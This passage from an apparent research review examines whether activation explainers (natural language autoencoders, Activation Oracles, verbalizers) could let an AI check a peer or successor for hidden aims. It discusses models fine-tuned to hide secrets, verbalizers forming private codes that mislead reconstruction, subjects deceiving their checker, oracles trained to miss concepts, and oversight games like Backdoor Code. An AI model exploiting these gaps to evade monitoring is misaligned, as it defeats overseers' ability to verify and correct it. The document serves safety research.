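Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge much of this in the original paper. They say that nothing in the training goal requires a description to be faithful, and that the verbalizer may infer things the activation doesn't contain. They also found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. They advise using NLAs to generate hypotheses and checking these by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour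 and often unavailable for hidden aims, which are what auditors most want to find.

A different reward could reduce false claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B, reports that most named entities in its descriptions were false. It also reports that a reward for factual accuracy made the descriptions more truthful without losing the information needed for reconstruction. The accuracy check relies only on exact matches with the text, so it can't help with claims about what the model intends.

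### Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned model

Training a new NLA for every version of a model would be expensive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually trained the Claude NLAs on a version from early in a model's fine-tuning. These NLAs also seemed to work on the pretrained model and on other versions branching off from it, though the researchers did not study this carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this reuse on the four open models. For each model, they measured how well the original NLA reconstructed the activations of 20 versions that other researchers had lightly fine-tuned to hide a secret word.

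The activation shift in the table is how far fine-tuning moved the activations on prompts about the secret word. A shift of 1 is as large as the usual variation between neutral prompts in the original model.

| Subject | Activation shift | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
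| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Only the NLA for Llama, the largest model, got clearly worse. Fine-tuning shifted Llama's activations the most, and its NLA also lost more FVE per unit of shift than the others. But the original Llama NLA had the highest FVE of the four, so even after the loss its FVE was roughly equal to that of the original Qwen NLA.

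This is weak evidence that NLAs for larger models transfer less well, because the only 70B model is also the only Llama. The two Gemma models allow a comparison within one family, and neither showed a significant loss on prompts about the secret. The amount of fine-tuning can matter even in a small model. The Qwen 7B NLA was unusable on a coding version of the model trained on more than 5 trillion additional tokens.

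Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried to recover the secret words by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and giving the difference to the verbalizer. Success did not rise steadily with model size. At their best token positions, the NLA for Qwen 7B named the secret more often than the one for Gemma 12B, and the NLA for Gemma 27B did better than the one for Llama 70B.

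### Activation Oracles, the supervised alternative

An Activation Oracle also reads activations, but it answers specific questions about them instead of writing a general description. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions and known answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that a wider variety of training tasks consistently improved the answers, including on tasks far from the training data. In one demonstration, an oracle revealed the secret word that another model had been trained to hide.

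A direct question is convenient when the auditor already has a suspicion, but it can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could change the scores by up to 10%. When they asked why the model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names. An NLA doesn't receive a question, so the auditor can't lead it this way.

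Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared the two methods on three versions of Qwen2.5 7B with harmful fine-tuning, such as training on bad medical advice. An agent used each method's output to try to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and received a grade from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.18 with an Activation Oracle and 2.67 with an NLA. An agent that could question the models but had no access to their activations scored 1.80. A simpler method that needs no trained explainer did best, at 3.55.

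*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares Activation Oracles and several other verbalizers on activations from two models of different sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, using questions about the gist and details of short texts. The paper's own method, AVPO, rebuilds the text from the activation, and a separate model answers the questions from the rebuilt text. After initial training, AVPO samples several versions of each text and learns to prefer the ones that lead to better answers. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

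| Method | Explainer | Llama 8B as subject | Mistral 24B as subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | Copy of the subject | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA, an earlier question-answering method | Copy of the subject | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | Qwen3 4B | 0.439 | 0.433 |
| AVPO, before preference training | Copy of the subject | 0.458 | 0.473 |
| AVPO, before preference training | Qwen3 4B | 0.389 | 0.411 |
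| AVPO, final | Copy of the subject | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| AVPO, final | Qwen3 4B | 0.624 | 0.638 |

The Activation Oracle scored 0.07 higher on the larger subject, but its explainer also grew from 8 to 24 billion parameters. When the same 4B explainer was used for both subjects, scores differed by at most 0.022, even though one subject was three times the size of the other. This suggests that the oracle's gain came mostly from the stronger explainer, although the subjects come from different families and the methods also differ.

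Before preference training, the subject's own copy was clearly ahead of the 4B model. After it, the 4B model was ahead on both subjects, by 0.016 on Llama and 0.051 on Mistral. As in the previous section, enough training seems to remove the advantage of starting from a copy, at least for questions about the contents of short texts.

AVPO's lead over the Activation Oracles is less certain because the model that graded the answers also supplied the rewards for AVPO's training. AVPO could therefore have learned to produce answers that this model scores highly. Preference training also made the rebuilt texts repetitive. With the 24B subject, at least half of the four-word phrases were repeats in 30% of the texts rebuilt by the 4B model and in 56% of those rebuilt by the subject's own copy.

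## What do the trends imply for an AI that checks a peer or a successor?

The trends suggest that an AI could write useful descriptions of a peer, and perhaps of a somewhat larger model, but not that it could tell from those descriptions whether the other model has acceptable values. The difference matters because OpenAI presented its 2023 method as part of a plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Under such a plan, the explainer would eventually have to check models at least as capable as itself.

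### Stronger, equal and weaker explainers

In most experiments the explainer was stronger than the model it explained. GPT-4 explained GPT-2 XL, and Llama 3.1 70B explained models about an eighth of its size. These results are a fair guide to how well a large model could audit a small one, but a poor one for checking a successor, because a weaker explainer may not be able to interpret what a stronger model is doing.

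When the explainer and the subject are equals, the explainer is usually a copy of the subject, and larger pairs have often scored higher. *SAEVerbalizer* trained Gemma 3 models of 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters to describe their own features, given only each feature's direction. A judge model decided whether each description agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. With equal training, and at a layer about a quarter of the way through each model, agreement rose from 20% for the 1B model to 33% for the 4B and 48% for the 27B.

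*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) found a similar rise in Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model described a topic from an activation, and the score depended on whether the right topic could be identified from the description. A larger model might do better only because it knows more about the topics, so the researchers also had each model describe the topics directly, without naming them. Scores on that task levelled off at an intermediate size, while scores for the descriptions from activations improved faster.

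A larger pair has both a stronger explainer and a larger subject. *SAEVerbalizer* partly separates these two factors with adapters that let the 27B explainer read the smaller models' features. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that agreed with Neuronpedia's.

| Subject | Explained by its own copy | Explained by the 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6 | 32.8 |
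| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 | 52.3 (the same model) |

The 27B explainer scored less than a point higher than a copy of the subject when explaining the 1B model, and almost 5 points lower when explaining the 4B model, even though it had twice as many training examples as those copies. The same explainer did much better on larger subjects, so most of the rise in scores seems to come from the subject. We would expect the opposite if larger models were harder to explain.

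However, the researchers tested only features whose existing descriptions a model had rated reliable, so the hardest features are missing. Each subject also had its own sparse autoencoder, and the adapters may have distorted some of the smaller models' features.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes closest to testing a weaker model's ability to check a stronger one. The scores of its 4B Qwen explainer did not fall on larger subjects, which went up to 34 billion parameters. But the test included nothing that only the larger model could work out. The 34B subject also dates from 2024 and the explainer from 2025, so the larger model may not have been much more capable.

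### What the two slopes would mean

Progress in AI produces better explainers, but it also produces larger models to explain. OpenAI said in 2023 that its approach "scales with the pace of AI development", but the reason it gave, that more capable assistants would write better explanations, covers only the explainer. The same announcement reported that the method worked poorly on larger models.

A hypothetical formula shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that

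score = a + b·log₁₀(explainer size) − c·log₁₀(subject size)

where a is a constant, b is the gain from making the explainer ten times larger, and c is the loss from making the subject ten times larger. If a model checks its peers and both grow tenfold, the score changes by b − c. If the explainer stays the same and the subject grows tenfold, the score falls by c.

The table uses 0.06 for b, which is roughly the rise in fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues reported between the 8B and 70B explainers, although the explainer may not account for all of it. The two values of c are invented. The last column gives 10 to the power c/b, the factor by which the explainer would have to grow to keep the score constant when the subject grows tenfold.

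| b | c | Both ten times larger | Only the subject ten times larger | Explainer growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 | 3.2 times |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.09 | 32 times |
| 0 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | No size is enough |
| 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | No size is enough |

Suppose a model's explanations of a peer score 0.76, and both models then grow a hundredfold. If each tenfold growth in the explainer adds 0.06 to the score (b), and each tenfold growth in the explained model subtracts 0.03 (c), the score rises to 0.82. If c is 0.09 instead, it falls to 0.70. If only the explained model grows, the score falls to 0.70 with the lower c and to 0.58 with the higher one. Guessing would score 0.5, not far below 0.58.

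For peers, OpenAI's claim holds only if b is larger than c. The claim doesn't help a fixed explainer, because b matters only while the explainer improves. If larger explainers have stopped writing better explanations, as Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores weakly suggest, b is close to zero and peers do no better than a fixed explainer.

This exercise is weakest on c, which researchers have not measured on the same scale as b. Bills and colleagues used simulation to find the fall in scores for neurons. Heap and colleagues found the rise for features, but it also appeared in models with random weights, so even the sign of c is uncertain for features.

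*Universal Activation Verbalizer* gives both slopes on one scale, though for a different kind of explainer and an easy task. Increasing the explainer from 0.6B to 14B raised the word-overlap score by 0.057, or about 0.04 for each tenfold increase. Replacing the 4B Gemma subject with the 12B one raised it by 0.003, so c was about zero or slightly negative. If that also held for difficult content, a fixed explainer could keep explaining its successors well for a long time. But it may well not hold, because the test used 64-token texts, which are no harder to understand when the subject is larger.

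Size is also only a proxy for capability. A successor can be more capable than its predecessor without being larger, and training can improve an explainer at a fixed size, as it did for Choi and colleagues' 8B model. A linear trend can't continue forever, since accuracy can't rise above 1 and shouldn't fall much below chance.

### Explaining a feature by its effects

Paulo and colleagues give a reason to expect c to be positive for very capable subjects. To explain a feature by the texts that activate it, the explainer has to approximate the computation that leads the subject to that feature, which may be too hard if the explainer can't do what the subject is doing. The feature's effect on the output may still be easy to explain, because the explainer only has to identify what becomes more common in the output when the feature is turned up.

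A successor might have a feature that is active when a mathematical proof contains an error. A checker that can't follow the proofs will see no difference between the texts that activate the feature and those that don't. But if turning the feature up makes the successor write "this step is wrong", even a weak checker can describe the effect.

A checker that knows what a feature does still doesn't know when the feature is active. A feature that makes a model refuse requests is reassuring if it activates on requests for help with a crime, but worrying if it activates on requests to shut the model down. The checker also has to explain which inputs activate the feature to tell these cases apart.

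Some effects are also hard to recognise. If a feature changes how a successor designs experiments, the checker has to judge the designs, and a less capable model may miss what changed. An effect may also have no single clear source. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens), warns that the relationship between attention and output may become more diffuse in larger models. A single word of output can depend on many components in many layers, so changing one of them might have no visible effect even if the whole group matters.

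The existing tests provide little evidence of how much this approach would help a weak checker. In He and colleagues' comparison, explanations from GPT-4o mini scored only about 3 points lower on the output test than those from much newer models. But the GPT-4o mini explanations came from Neuronpedia, which bases its descriptions on the texts that activate a feature. The comparison therefore didn't test what a weak explainer would write after seeing the effects, and the small gap doesn't establish that describing effects takes less skill.

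A checker could also explain the subject one layer at a time. Each unit computes a fairly simple function of the layer before it, so a checker with good descriptions of the earlier units would have only a short step left to explain, however capable the whole model was. But errors compound, so if the descriptions preserved 95% of what mattered at each step, only about 21% would be left after 30 steps. The number of possible combinations of components across layers also grows with the model, and the same survey lists this growth among the obstacles for subjects of 70 billion parameters or more.

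Describing effects would therefore help a weaker checker with some features, probably including some it could not explain any other way. The checker would still have to understand the situations in which its successor acts.

### Why a good description does not verify values

To verify a model's values, a checker has to know what the model would do in a wide range of situations, including untested ones. An explanation score can be high even when the checker doesn't know this.

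The most important features for safety may be rare. A feature that activates once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens, the size Paulo and colleagues used. In their sample, the share of features in the larger Gemma dictionary that never activated fell from 15% with passages of 256 tokens to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens. Some features evidently activate only in longer passages, and a plan that a model forms over a long task could easily involve such features.

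An average score also hides errors in the few features that matter. If a dictionary has a million features and only ten bear on whether the model would deceive its users, the median score would barely change if the explanations of all ten were wrong. Even if each of the ten explanations has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. The average also leaves out anything the dictionary fails to capture.

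Values are also the kind of content that current verbalizers read worst. The 4B explainer in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* was better at retrieving concrete facts about people and things than abstract or emotional content. When the researchers removed the activation but kept the explainer's fine-tuning, it still did much better than the untrained model on classification questions, because it had learned what answers to expect. It did much worse on factual questions, which required the activation. A checker asked whether another model is honest could likewise give a plausible answer that depends little on the activation.

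Explainers also rarely indicate when they don't know. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) repeats a warning from Karvonen and colleagues that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. It also cites findings that a language model's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct, while a simple classifier trained on the model's activations can predict correctness. Developers of an AI checker would therefore need to measure its reliability separately instead of asking it how sure it is.

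Reconstruction, the test that natural language autoencoders rely on, doesn't solve the problem. Denamganaï describes an early system by Chalnev whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But simple classifiers did better than the system's decoder at sorting the same activations into categories. Chalnev concluded that the high matching score mostly confirmed that the cycle from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

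*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested reconstruction in an artificial setting where the researchers knew which statements were true. Pairs of verbalizers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. The share of statements that reconstruction relied on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true. Two obvious changes to the training did not fix this. One rewarded the verbalizer for better-grounded statements, but the score rose only because different sentences counted towards it.

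Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their NLAs for Claude models, but a description without codes can still be wrong.

These problems would all arise even if the subject had no aims of its own. They get worse if the subject has a reason to mislead its checker, because its behaviour during a test is then weaker evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. Explaining the subject's internals is attractive because it doesn't rely on the subject's own account. That advantage shrinks if the explainer is a copy of the subject, or if the only way to confirm an explanation is to watch how the subject behaves.

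*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* similarly concludes that when the stakes are high, people must always check the descriptions its method produces against stricter methods, such as experiments on the model's internals. It also warns that good explanations could lead people to trust a model too much, and that a model that better understands its own workings might be more capable of deception. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its method was still far from revealing behaviour such as dishonesty.

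An explainer can still be very useful without verifying anything. In Anthropic's audits, researchers used descriptions from NLAs to decide where to look, then found the cause in the training data. One true description of a bad motive can be enough to start an investigation, but a bad motive could still exist even if a thousand descriptions are harmless.

### A copy, a fine-tuned successor or a new architecture

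A copy of the subject model is the easiest explainer to train because it already works in the subject's internal format and needs few examples. It may also understand whatever the subject understands, unlike a weaker outside model.

But a copy also starts with any false belief or bad aim that training gave the subject, and further training as an explainer may not remove it. A second checker helps only if it catches problems the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 20% of problems independently, only 4% get past both, but if they always miss the same problems, 20% still get through.

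Training an explainer closely on one subject can even create a blind spot. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers fine-tuned subjects to represent a concept internally without revealing it, then trained oracles on those subjects' activations. They found that this training can cause an oracle to miss the hidden concept.

Using both a copy of the subject and a model from another developer as explainers is probably better than using either alone. The copy could supply detailed descriptions, and the outside model, with its different training data, could look for things the copy fails to mention. The outside model would be somewhat less accurate, but its errors would be less likely to match the subject's.

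If developers make a successor by fine-tuning the existing model, the old explainer may still work. Llama 3 8B, for example, explained the later Llama 3.1 8B almost as well as that model explained itself. The checker can also compare activations before and after fine-tuning to focus on what is new. But the old explainer was not trained on what is new, so it may be less accurate there. The NLA for Llama 3.3 70B lost the most accuracy on prompts about the secret that fine-tuning had added.

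A successor with a new architecture has no such shared format, so the old explainer needs an adapter. *SAEVerbalizer* trains its adapter on matched activations, which requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, and a new model might not. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* instead trains the adapter on questions about known texts. When the researchers kept a 4B explainer's earlier fine-tuning and trained only a new adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, the explainer scored 0.257 on word overlap, compared with 0.274 after full training.

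This is encouraging because the correct answers come from the texts, so nobody has to explain the new model before training the adapter. But the adapter learns to translate only what the texts contain. If the successor represents something that is missing from the texts and that the old explainer has no concept for, the adapter has no examples to learn it from.

Developers could also make the successor easier to explain. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, adding a module of human-readable concepts changed the rate at which performance improved with computing power by only a small, fixed amount. Such a design may therefore sacrifice little performance, at least up to the 8 billion parameters tested. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* trains the subject so that its activations are easier to decode. In the hypothetical formula, this would lower c instead of raising b. This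 method requires control over the successor's training, so it suits a developer checking its own next model better than an outside auditor.

### What weaker overseers have managed on other tasks

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the search for procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Results from this research can serve only as analogies here, because the overseers judge only answers and actions and don't explain activations.

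*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an early approach, examines whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can be more accurate than those labels. The hope is that the strong model can already do the task, so the labels only have to identify which task to do. Its answers should then differ from the weak model's where the weak model is wrong.

Similarly, the Llama 3.1 8B explainer in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had a slightly higher simulation score than the labels it learned from. A weak model could perhaps write rough descriptions of a successor's features, and the successor could learn from them to describe itself more accurately than those descriptions do. But the weak model could not then confirm the improved descriptions, and the successor would be the only source of information about itself.

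According to the theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to perform well on new cases and estimate its own uncertainty well, and the strong model should not train on the weak labels for so long that it learns their mistakes. Current activation oracles would have trouble estimating their uncertainty well enough.

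Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effects of the overseer's ability and the opponent's ability separately. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. Each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. With E₁ for the overseer's rating in a game and E₂ for the opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

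1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so an opponent rated 400 points higher wins about 10 times in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. They assumed that a rating in a game rises in a straight line with general ability, except where a model is too weak to play or already plays as well as possible. This gives two slopes, one for the overseer and one for the opponent, much like b and c.

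| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Overseer's estimated success, 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated crisis | Overseer | 9.4% |

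The overseer gained more from general ability in three of the four games, but its estimated success was low in all of them. Even the 51.7% for Debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Gaining more from general ability is therefore not enough if the overseer starts too far behind. The same would apply to an explainer with b larger than c whose explanations were poor to begin with.

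Engels and colleagues also studied a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final target is 400 points above the first overseer and both roles gain equally from general ability. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, a single step has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each has a 76% chance and both together have a 58% chance. With four equal steps, the overall chance falls to 52%. Without the overseer's advantage, the chance is 9% with one step and 6% with two.

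If the analogy holds, using each model to check its immediate successor makes sense only when models can already explain equally capable models quite reliably. Otherwise, each additional step would add another chance to fail.

The games may understate how well explainers would do, since an overseer that could read the opponent's activations would have more information. They may also overstate it, because researchers told the opponents to behave badly instead of training them to, and because the calculation treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues note that the steps may depend on one another, so errors could build up or partly cancel out.

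A dependence of this kind already exists in NLAs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries used to start training the NLA for its successor, Opus 4.6. The Qwen experiment with deliberately false summaries suggests that these initial summaries can have a lasting effect.
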